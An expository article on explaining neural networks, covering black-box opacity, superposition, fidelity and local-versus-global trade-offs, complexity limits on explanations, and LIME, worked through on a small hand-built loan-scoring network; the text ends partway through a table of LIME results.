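# Neural networks as black boxes: fidelity and global understanding in LIME, Anchors and SHAP

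## Why a trained neural network is hard to explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers using examples. Neural networks label photographs, score loan applications and generate chatbot text, often accurately, but the engineers who build them usually cannot explain in understandable terms why a particular input led to a particular output. Such a model is called a *black box* because people can observe its outputs but cannot understand the reasons for them.

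LIME, Anchors and SHAP explain individual predictions of a neural network without examining its internals. Each method feeds the network altered versions of an input, records the outputs, and uses them to produce a short explanation, such as a list of the words in an email that counted most towards the label "spam". How accurate these explanations can be depends on what makes the network hard to understand.

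### How a network computes its output

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Units that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. For a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, the whole calculation is

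f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give the same formula for one of the two main building blocks of the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Without the ReLU, the network would only multiply and add, and there would be little to explain. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the layers would collapse into one, and a reader could find the combined weight of each input in a single list. The ReLU prevents this by passing a unit's sum forward when the unit is on and zero when it is off. The input determines which units are on, so the combined weights also depend on the input. A layer of n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with its own list of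 combined weights.

Training sets the network's weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and a loss function, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. An optimisation procedure then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. As Barez and colleagues observe, people therefore specify how the model learns but not what it learns. Lipton (2016) also points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that training a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network, one with many layers, will work on a new problem.

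A network small enough to check by hand shows the parts together. The example network, as it may be called, has three yes/no features, A, B and C, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its score is

f = ReLU(A + B − 1) + 0.7C

and a score of at least 0.6 means approval, say of a loan application. The hidden unit adds A and B and subtracts 1, so its output is 1 when both features hold and 0 otherwise. C contributes 0.7 by itself. For an applicant with A = B = C = 1 the score is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and the application succeeds. Over all eight possible inputs, approval follows whenever C holds or A and B hold together, which makes five of the eight. (The weights here are hand-picked. Training plays no part.)

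### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Real networks differ from this one first in size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a first layer of 1,000 units that each read all of them has more than 150 million weights. Lipton proposes a strict test called simulatability, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but given the limits of human cognition, he thinks the room for disagreement covers only several orders of magnitude. At one weight per second, just reading the weights of a network with a billion of them would take more than thirty years.

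Whether a model passes this test depends less on its type than people often suppose. A very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can fail, while a compact network can pass, as the example network easily does. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

Having time to inspect every weight would not be enough, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the example network, A adds one point to the score when B holds and nothing when B does not, although the weight on A is 1 in both cases. Three yes/no features have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion, and a network with several layers can respond differently to any of them. A weight in the first layer shows how strongly an input feeds into one unit, but the input's effect on the final output also depends on the rest of that layer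 and the layers after it.

A network's inputs may also mean little to a person. A, B and C might stand for facts about an applicant, who would understand a sentence containing them. But a pixel value is the brightness of one colour at one spot, and hardly anyone would accept "because the green value at row 112, column 87 was 0.43" as a reason for calling a picture a dog, however exact it was. Explanations therefore tend to refer to patches of the picture for image classifiers, words for text classifiers, and columns for models that work on tables. These units are called *interpretable features*, and they may differ from the numbers that the network receives. Someone has to choose them and decide what it means for a patch or a word to be missing.

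Even when a model's inputs are meaningful, the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model for flu risk, the association with vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader can inspect every number in such a model and still draw the wrong conclusion by taking the vaccination weight at face value.

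### Units that serve several concepts

Another way to explain a prediction would be to say what each hidden unit stands for and list the units that were on. This works in the example network, whose one hidden unit stands for "A and B". In trained networks, however, a unit often responds to several things with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. The definition in Barez and colleagues also requires that intervening on the neuron change the model's behaviour for both of the concepts in question, so it is not enough for the neuron to be active when they appear.

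The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share them. "Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents internally, not an input column. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network learned to give the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

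The pentagon works when one feature is present but can fail when two are. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. A feature with value 1 then also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two features further away. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes these false readings and leaves 0.69 of the true one. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19. The bias then removes both, leaving a reading only for the absent feature between them. Sharing dimensions is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. It also means that anyone who inspected either dimension alone would find it responding to a mixture of features.

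How much superposition occurs in networks that people use is still unsettled. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models, although some observations agreed with them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in the later layers, which presumably detect rarer things. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. For example, if a network represents two concepts with two neurons, but the concept directions are turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues write in *Feature Superposition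 in Neural Networks* (2026) that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

A 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, also casts doubt on labels for single units. People confidently described 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions and 80 per cent of actual neuron coordinates. If people can find a theme in the examples that most strongly activate a random direction, finding one for a neuron is weak evidence that the network uses that concept.

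Polysemantic neurons make a prediction hard to explain, whether superposition or something else causes them. Because each one mixes several concepts, a list of the active units does not show the reasons for the prediction. Researchers who study the inside of networks have responded by looking for patterns across many units, while LIME, Anchors and SHAP avoid the problem by not using the units at all.

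### Secrecy, expertise and the purpose of an explanation

People also call a model a black box for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate corporate or state secrecy, by a reader's lack of technical training, and by the mismatch between machine learning at scale and human reasoning. Each kind has to be addressed differently. Logistic regression, for example, puts a weighted sum through a fixed curve, and Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose it partly for its interpretability. If a lender keeps the weights of such a model secret, disclosing them would do much to help a borrower understand the score. If the borrower cannot read the formula, an adviser can explain it. Neither disclosure nor technical help makes a network with a billion weights understandable, and even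 its own engineers, who have both the weights and the training, have the same difficulty as everyone else.

These obstacles often occur together. A company may refuse to release a network that nobody could interpret even if it were released. Methods that only need to query the model can still run if the company allows enough queries. But a good explanation from such a method doesn't show that secrecy was harmless, because an outsider with access to the training data might have asked different questions.

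Lipton argued in 2016 that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning and that papers use the word for several different aims: grounds for trusting a model, hypotheses about causes in the world, assurance that the model will hold up under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. Lipton recalls a model described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015 that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the score" would thus be a correct explanation of the model's output but dangerous as medical advice. Someone about to use the model to decide who gets treated first would need that explanation as a warning.

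Lipton asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it and then show evidence that the method meets the definition. For LIME, Anchors and SHAP, the natural definition is that an explanation should correctly describe what the model does, whether or not the model is right about the world. This definition is modest, but it is not easy to apply, as the example network shows.

### How much did A matter?

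The example network has almost none of the obstacles described so far. Its formula fits on one line, its inputs are facts one can name, its hidden unit has a single meaning, and nothing about it is secret. We can still ask how much A mattered to the score of 1.7 for the applicant with A = B = C = 1.

| What one might mean by the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far does the score fall if A alone becomes 0? | By 1, from 1.7 to 0.7 |
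| How far does it fall if B is already 0? | Not at all; it stays at 0.7 |
| Does the approval depend on A? | No, since 0.7 still clears the threshold of 0.6 |
| Would it depend on A if C were 0? | Yes; the score would drop from 1 to 0 |
| How much does A add on average over all applicants? | 0.5 if B holds for half of them, 0.9 if it holds for nine in ten |

Every answer in the table is correct. They differ because A matters only in combination with B, and the question doesn't specify B's value. The last row is perhaps the most awkward, because it makes A's importance for one applicant depend on the other applicants.

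Dividing the score among the features does not solve the difficulty. Removing A lowers the score by 1 point, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing C lowers it by 0.7. These drops add up to 2.7, although the score is only 1.7, because the point that A and B produce together is counted twice. Giving A and B half a point each would correct the sum, but nothing in the weights requires an equal split, so whoever chooses that rule has to justify it on other grounds.

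There are therefore two separate difficulties. With a large network, people do not know how the output changes across all the inputs that matter, although more computing power can reduce this ignorance. With the example network, they know this completely but still have to decide which comparison they want. More computing power cannot settle that decision, and any method that returns a single number for A relies on a particular comparison, whether or not its user noticed.

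### Explaining a network from outside

A *post-hoc* explanation is computed after training and is separate from the model it describes. Lipton sees its main advantage as making a model easier to understand without changing it, and so without sacrificing accuracy. He also warns that a method optimised to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations. A post-hoc method is *model-agnostic* if it needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, not its weights. The same program can then explain a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a model behind a company's web interface.

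Explanations can also be *global*, covering the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant for, or *local*, covering its behaviour at or near one input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that a small decision tree is its own global explanation, because a person can understand the whole tree. The paper describes the explanations from LIME, Anchors and SHAP as typically local, accounting for one prediction and perhaps for the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

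One way to produce either kind is to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the network. One surrogate for the example network is g = A + 0.7C, which leaves out B. It gives the correct score on the four inputs where B holds. On the other four, it is off by one point in the two cases where A holds. So g is exactly right for applicants like the one with A = B = C = 1 as long as B stays fixed, but it is wrong as a description of the whole network.

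*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does over a stated set of inputs. The surrogate g matches the model on the first set of inputs but only partly on the full set. There are several ways to measure fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses the share of examples on which the explanation and the model give the same classification. By that measure g scores seven out of eight, since it differs from the model only for an applicant with A alone. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the average error of the surrogate's predictions, so lower is better. With squared error, g scores 0.25. A report of high fidelity is hard to interpret unless it states both the measure and the set of inputs.

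Some authors require more than matching outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) argues that global surrogates lack full fidelity because they usually work differently from the model they imitate. For example, the formula A × B + 0.7C agrees with the example network on all eight inputs, so its fidelity is complete when measured on outputs. But it is false as a description of the network's internal steps, because the network never multiplies A by B. A method that only queries the model cannot distinguish this formula from the network's own on these inputs, so it can guarantee only that the outputs match.

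The user usually chooses the set of inputs. An explanation method's *hyperparameters* are the settings its user chooses, such as the number of altered inputs or how far they may stray from the original. Changing them can change the explanation even though the network stays the same. If the altered inputs all keep B = 1, the best-fitting linear surrogate of the example network gives A a weight of 1. If they cover all eight combinations equally, the weight is 0.5. Both weights are correct for the inputs used, but an applicant who receives one without the setting that produced it cannot know which inputs it applies to.

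## Choosing between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

Anyone explaining a network first has to decide which inputs the explanation should cover. An explanation of one applicant's result can be short and exact, but one that covers every applicant has to describe everything the network does. If the network is complicated, that explanation will be either very long or partly inaccurate. So there is a trade-off between fidelity, length and *reach*, the set of inputs over which the explanation holds.

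The example network is simple enough to avoid the trade-off. The rule "approve if C holds, or if A and B both hold" is short and gives the right decision for all eight possible applicants. For a network with a billion weights, a printout of the weights is exact and covers every input, but nobody can read it. A decision tree with ten leaves is readable and covers every input, but it will probably be wrong about many of them. A statement like "for applicants close to this one, income counts for more than age" may be readable and accurate, but perhaps only for a tiny group. LIME, Anchors and SHAP give explanations of this last kind.

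### Which questions need which reach

An applicant who contests a refusal is asking about one prediction. Suppose A holds for this applicant but B and C do not, so the score is 0. The score would have been 1 if B had also held, or 0.7 if C had, and either would have been enough for approval. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the network treats anyone else.

Debugging usually starts with one prediction and then widens. When an engineer finds a wrong refusal, a local explanation can suggest a cause, but the engineer also needs to know how many other inputs trigger the same fault. In the pneumonia model that Lipton discusses, an explanation for one patient could reveal that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The engineer would have to test other patients to learn whether it did so for all asthma patients or only for the young ones.

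Approving a model for use raises questions about its behavior on every input. Suppose the law forbids the lender to use C. For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, removing C lowers the score from 1.7 to 1, which is still an approval, so this decision does not depend on C. But for the six possible applicants who lack A or B, C alone decides the outcome. A reviewer who looked only at applicants with both A and B would approve a network that relies on C in three-quarters of all cases. A single local explanation can show that the network uses C, but showing that it never does requires covering every input.

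In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that each yes/no feature is either redundant for every input or necessary for at least one. A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing it alone can change the prediction. So if a network uses a protected characteristic such as gender at all, there is at least one possible applicant whose decision would flip if only that characteristic changed. However, it is hard for a reviewer to find that applicant among all the possible combinations of features.

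### A small network with 1,024 straight pieces

The trade-off can be severe even in a tiny network. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the *tent map*, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0:

m(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and m(x) = 2 − 2x for x from ½ to 1.

Two ReLU units can compute it on this range, where m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). The output also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to a second copy. Ten copies in a row make a network with ten hidden layers of two units each and a total of 61 weights and biases, some of them zero.

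Each copy doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, because it stretches the range to twice its length and folds it back on itself. One copy gives two pieces, so the whole network of ten copies gives 1,024, which form a zigzag of 512 identical teeth. Each piece is 1/1,024 wide and has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024.

Consider the input x = 0.3. The ten copies turn it into 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, ending at 0.8. The graph is falling there, so an exact local explanation is that the output drops by 1.024 for every thousandth added to x. This holds from about 0.2998 to 0.3008, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the range. At x = 0.301 it predicts an output of −0.224, whereas the network returns 0.224. (The slope alone is right on half the range, since half the pieces fall. But the line that it belongs to gives the right output only on its own piece.)

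Describing the graph exactly over the whole range takes all 1,024 straight lines. If every input is weighted equally, the single line with the smallest squared error is flat, at a height of ½. It is flat because the graph is symmetric about x = ½, so a downward trend on the right cancels any upward trend on the left. This line explains none of the variance in the output. A reader who relied on it would conclude that x has no effect, although x alone determines the output.

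Accounts of intermediate length are not much better. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) constructs a family of such functions, in which composing k maps with p bends each gives (p + 1)^k pieces, and counts bends to limit how well a function with fewer pieces can imitate them. By the same reasoning, an account made of 100 lines changes line at only 99 points, so at least 413 of the 512 teeth are each crossed by a single straight line. The best line across a whole tooth is flat and explains none of its variance, so 100 lines can explain at most 19 per cent of the total variance.

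All of this assumes that the explanation consists of straight lines. If other descriptions are allowed, "fold the range in half and stretch it back to full length, ten times over" describes the entire network briefly and exactly. The trade-off therefore depends on what the explanation is allowed to contain as well as on the network. LIME uses straight lines because it fits a weighted linear model around one input.

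The zigzag also has hand-picked weights, and training may produce nothing like it. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) reports a result by Guido Montúfar on how many pieces a deep network can have. A ReLU network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least n₀, can compute functions with on the order of (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^(n₀) pieces. For one input, two units per layer and ten layers, the formula gives 2⁹ × 2 = 1,024, the same as the zigzag. But the formula describes what some choice of weights can achieve, so it doesn't give the number of pieces in a network trained on loan applications.

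### How long an accurate explanation has to be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) avoids choosing a vocabulary by using an explanation's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation's output for every input. The zigzag network is simple by this measure because a few lines of code reproduce it.

If an explanation is much simpler than the network in this sense, the two must differ on at least one input, because otherwise the explanation's short program would also be a program for the network. This does not determine how often they differ or by how much, and the explanation could be wrong about only one photograph in a billion.

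To quantify the error, Rao assumes that the network is *Lipschitz*, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the explanation must stay within δ of the network's output everywhere. One such explanation divides the input space into cubes and lists the output at the centre of each. The cubes must be small enough that the output cannot change by more than δ between the centre and any other point in the cube. Rao calculates that this list takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits, treating d as fixed. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the list needs five cubes for one input number, 64 for two, and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

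Rao concludes that the complexity of global explanations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. The list of cubes does not prove this by itself, because it shows only that exponentially many bits are enough. Rao also gives a lower bound, but solving it for the length shows that roughly d · log(L/δ) bits are required, which grows only linearly with d.

A counting argument proves that, in the worst case, the length of an explanation of the whole model grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into four gives 4¹⁰ cells, a little over a million. A function can have a small bump in each cell, either up or down, with a height of 0.125. If two such functions differ in some cell, they are 0.25 apart at its centre, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Every pattern of bumps therefore needs its own explanation, and because there are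 more than a million independent choices of up or down, most patterns need an explanation about a million bits long.

Most networks in use are presumably more regular than a random pattern of bumps. Their inputs may also fill only a small part of the space. Rao proves that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the explanation only has to be accurate on average over those data, the dimension of that surface replaces d in the exponent. For a table with 1,000 columns whose rows lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10.

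For a local explanation, which has to hold within a distance r of one input, Rao gives a complexity on the order of log(Lr/δ), again with d fixed. When r is no larger than δ/L, the output cannot change by more than δ within that distance of the input, so the explanation only needs to record one number.

The proof is less convincing for larger neighbourhoods. It divides the neighbourhood into small cells and assumes that a program returns the right value for each, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. This gap cannot be closed in general, because a large enough neighbourhood contains the whole input space. A logarithmic limit at every radius would therefore apply to global explanations too, and the bumps rule that out. Rao's argument does support an advantage for local explanations in neighbourhoods where the output barely changes. For the zigzag network, with L = 1,024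 and δ = 0.1, such a neighbourhood extends about 0.0001 to either side of the input.

A weaker result of Rao's holds at any radius. For a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, because any global explanation can also serve as a local one.

Rao also concludes that no regulation can both allow AI systems of unlimited capability and require explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. The theorems show that a much simpler explanation has some error. Whether that error is negligible depends on the model and its use, so the general claim seems stronger than the proof. More practically, Rao suggests that a requirement for explanations should specify how much error it tolerates. It would also need to specify the cases over which the error is measured, since an error of 5 per cent over all applicants could be an error of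 100 per cent for a small group of them.

### The cost of complete fidelity

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that does not require the model to be smooth. It applies to any computable model that assigns probabilities to its outputs, such as a chatbot. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term, their inequality is

expected log perplexity + expected length of explanation ≥ expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity.

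*Log perplexity* measures how badly the model predicts the right output, so lower is better. It is 1 bit if the model gives that output a probability of ½, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024.

The length is the number of bits in a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation *completely faithful* if a fixed program can use it to calculate each of the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. In the basic version of the theorem, this must hold for only one input.

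The quantity on the right measures how complicated the environment is. For a given input, it is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from that input. "Expected" means averaged over the inputs and outputs that actually occur. The quantity is close to zero if the right output is always a copy of the input, but it may be large if the right output is a long and original answer to a question.

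The inequality holds because a good model with a short explanation would let us compress the right answers. Someone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use a standard coding method to give probable outputs short codes. An output with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, takes about 10 bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that reconstructs the output, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program.

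Suppose the right answers to a set of questions have a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity on them is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the small terms, a completely faithful explanation needs about 8,000 bits, or some 1,140 characters at 7 bits each. If the model improves on the same questions, the explanation has to be longer.

Suzuki and Wang infer that a complex environment, a good model, a readable explanation and complete fidelity cannot all occur together. They use shortness as a stand-in for readability, because people cannot read or remember very long texts. A large model's weights, for instance, are a completely faithful explanation but far too long to read. Suzuki and Wang argue that a regular explanation, which might be easy to follow despite its length, always has a short equivalent. For example, the 1,024 lines of the zigzag can be replaced by the instruction to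 fold ten times.

The inequality is less restrictive than this conclusion suggests. The 1,140 characters in the example above are only about 200 words, which anyone can read. An output's complexity is never much greater than its length, because a program can produce the output by simply containing it. For a single input, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A loan decision is one bit long, so the theorem requires almost no explanation for one applicant. "Approved with probability 1" would be completely faithful in this sense, although it gives no reason for the approval. The inequality is more restrictive when one treats a million applications as a single input and their million decisions as a single output, because the complexity on the right can then be much larger.

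The complexity also has to come from something that a model can learn. If the right response to every prompt were 1,000 fresh coin tosses, its complexity would be about 1,000 bits. But the best possible model would give every sequence the same probability, so its log perplexity would also be 1,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" would be a short and complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang show that complexity and log perplexity need not be this close in general. They acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment, and that it is only a hypothesis that complexity is high where language models operate.

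The theorem covers only complete fidelity. It does not apply to an explanation that gets the model's probabilities right to within 1 per cent, or to one that is exact for 999 inputs in 1,000, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on such explanations to future work. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application. Where someone needs an exact account, they point to the option of using the surrogate in place of the network. If a lender made its decisions with the ten-leaf decision tree, the explanation would be exact for every applicant, but the lender would lose any extra accuracy the network provided.

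### When the whole model is easier to explain

So far, explanations that cover more inputs have been longer or less accurate. But for some kinds of explanation, explaining the whole model takes less computing time than explaining a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues proved this in 2024 for *sufficient* sets of features. A set is sufficient for one prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, C alone is sufficient, and so are A and B together. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every possible input. In the example network, only the full set A, B, C qualifies, because each feature can change the outcome for at least one applicant.

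The table gives their classification of the problem of finding the smallest sufficient set.

| Model | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable. Every known algorithm for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still if these classes are different, as most computer scientists believe. So explaining the whole ReLU network in this way is hard, but less hard than explaining one of its predictions.

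A prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. Suppose a model answers yes when at least ten of twenty features hold, and all twenty hold for a given input. Any ten of them guarantee the answer, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. For other models, these sets may differ in size, and a search for the smallest may have to compare a great many.

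A whole model has only one minimal sufficient set. If two sets are both globally sufficient, changing the features outside either set never alters a prediction. Making both changes in turn doesn't alter it either, so the features the two sets share are sufficient on their own. An algorithm can therefore go through the features in any order, drop each one that isn't needed, and always reach the same set. For a neural network, this takes one check per feature, and each check can be slow. The checks use a verification tool, a program that proves whether any input violates a stated condition.

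For linear classifiers, by contrast, explaining one prediction is easier. Each feature's contribution to that prediction is its weight times its value, so an algorithm can rank the features and take the largest contributions first. Deciding whether a feature ever matters is harder, because it requires checking whether some combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the threshold for this feature to change the prediction. That is similar to searching a list of numbers for a subset with a given sum, a well-known hard problem. The global question can also be harder for ReLU networks. An algorithm can check whether a yes/no feature is necessary for one prediction by flipping it and running the network again, but deciding whether it is necessary for every prediction is coNP-complete.

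A strictly sufficient set for the whole model may include nearly every feature, because almost every feature matters to some input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a looser version of global sufficiency. For each input, they keep the chosen features at their values, draw the others at random, and measure how often the prediction stays the same. The set's global score is the average of this frequency over all inputs, and the set qualifies if its score reaches a chosen threshold. If all eight applicants in the example network are equally likely, C alone scores 0.81, while A and B together score 0.63.

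For a single prediction, fixing more features can make this figure worse. For the refused applicant for whom only A holds, fixing C at no and choosing A and B at random leads to refusal in 75 per cent of cases. Fixing A at yes as well lowers the figure to 50 per cent. A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, because removing two features may work when removing either one alone does not.

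However, fixing another feature never lowers the score averaged over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues use this to prove that a simple search finds a minimal global set of features in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The search starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. Their proof relies on a finite dataset to represent the distribution of inputs, so the result describes the model only as far as the data represent the inputs it receives in use. A minimal set is one from which no feature can be dropped, but a different set may be smaller. If the features are also independent of one another, a similar search that adds features one by one finds a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. By contrast, finding even a minimal set for a single prediction of a neural network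 is NP-hard.

These results do not conflict with the limits on length, because "global" here refers to a list of features. Such a list can never be longer than the number of inputs, however complicated the network is, and it leaves out how the features combine. A strictly sufficient list is enough for a reviewer to determine whether the lender's network ever uses C, but it does not help predict what the network will do. The zigzag network has a single input, x, so its only minimal sufficient set is x. An algorithm finds this set immediately, and the set is correct over the entire range, but it does not describe any of the 1,024 slopes.

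## Computing a LIME explanation and what it guarantees

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to get an explanation that is short enough to read and accurate near one input.

### From one input to a list of coefficients

Suppose a network has labelled an email as spam, and the email contains 100 different words. LIME then takes six steps:

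1. Choose the interpretable features. Here, each feature is the presence of one word, so the original email has all 100 features on.
2. Generate altered emails by switching random features off, which deletes those words wherever they occur. The rule for doing this is the *perturbation distribution*.
3. Query the network on each altered email and record the probability of "spam".
4. Give each altered email a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
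5. Select K features, for example ten words.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words, with the heavily weighted emails counting most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If "prize" has a coefficient of 0.2, its presence adds 0.2 to the linear model's predicted probability of spam. Whether it adds the same amount to the network's prediction depends on how well the linear model fits the network.

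For images, the interpretable features are usually *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches that were switched off. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the standard software works slightly differently. It keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, and fills each removed patch with that patch's average colour.

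Tables of numbers need more preparation, because a column such as income has no obvious "off". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software divides each column into bins, by default four with a quarter of the data in each. An interpretable feature is then a statement such as "income is between 20,000 and 35,000". To alter an input, the software picks a random bin for every column and draws a value from it. The feature is on if the chosen bin contains the original value. Because the software draws each column independently, it can produce combinations that don't occur in the data, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

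LIME's running time depends mainly on the number of altered inputs and the time the model takes per query. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

### The objective and the kernel

Among the linear models it considers, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

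L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network and x is the input to explain. The first term, the local loss, measures how badly the surrogate imitates the network near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered inputs. Each of them has two forms: z is what the network receives, such as an email with some words missing, and z′ is the matching list of ones and zeros that the surrogate receives. The squared difference penalises one large error more than several small ones. The weight πₓ(z) makes errors near x count most, and comes from an exponential kernel:

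πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / s²)

Here D is a distance and s is the *kernel width*. The original input has a weight of 1, an altered input at distance s has 0.37, and one at distance 2s has 0.02. A small s makes the fit depend on the nearest altered inputs, while a very large s makes all altered inputs count about equally.

The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and to infinity otherwise. With K = 10, the explanation cannot include an eleventh word, no matter how much it would improve the fit.

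Finding the best ten words out of 100 by trying every set would take about 17 trillion fits, so LIME uses a shortcut based on the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients. Under a heavy penalty, all the coefficients are zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the model, and LIME selects K features this way. It then refits their coefficients without the Lasso penalty, which would shrink them.

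The distance measure also affects which samples count as near. For text and images, the software measures distance between lists of ones and zeros, so a sample's weight depends only on how many features are turned off. A film review with "not" deleted is therefore as far from the original as one with "the" deleted.

### LIME on the example network

The example network has the score f = ReLU(A + B − 1) + 0.7C, and the applicant whose score we explain has A = B = C = 1. Turning a feature off sets it to 0. There are only eight combinations, so we can query each one once instead of sampling. Setting K = 3 keeps every feature. If D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, D² equals k, the number of features that are off, so the weight is exp(−k/s²).

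With s = 2, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = −0.32 + 0.56A + 0.56B + 0.70C

| A, B, C | Weight | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
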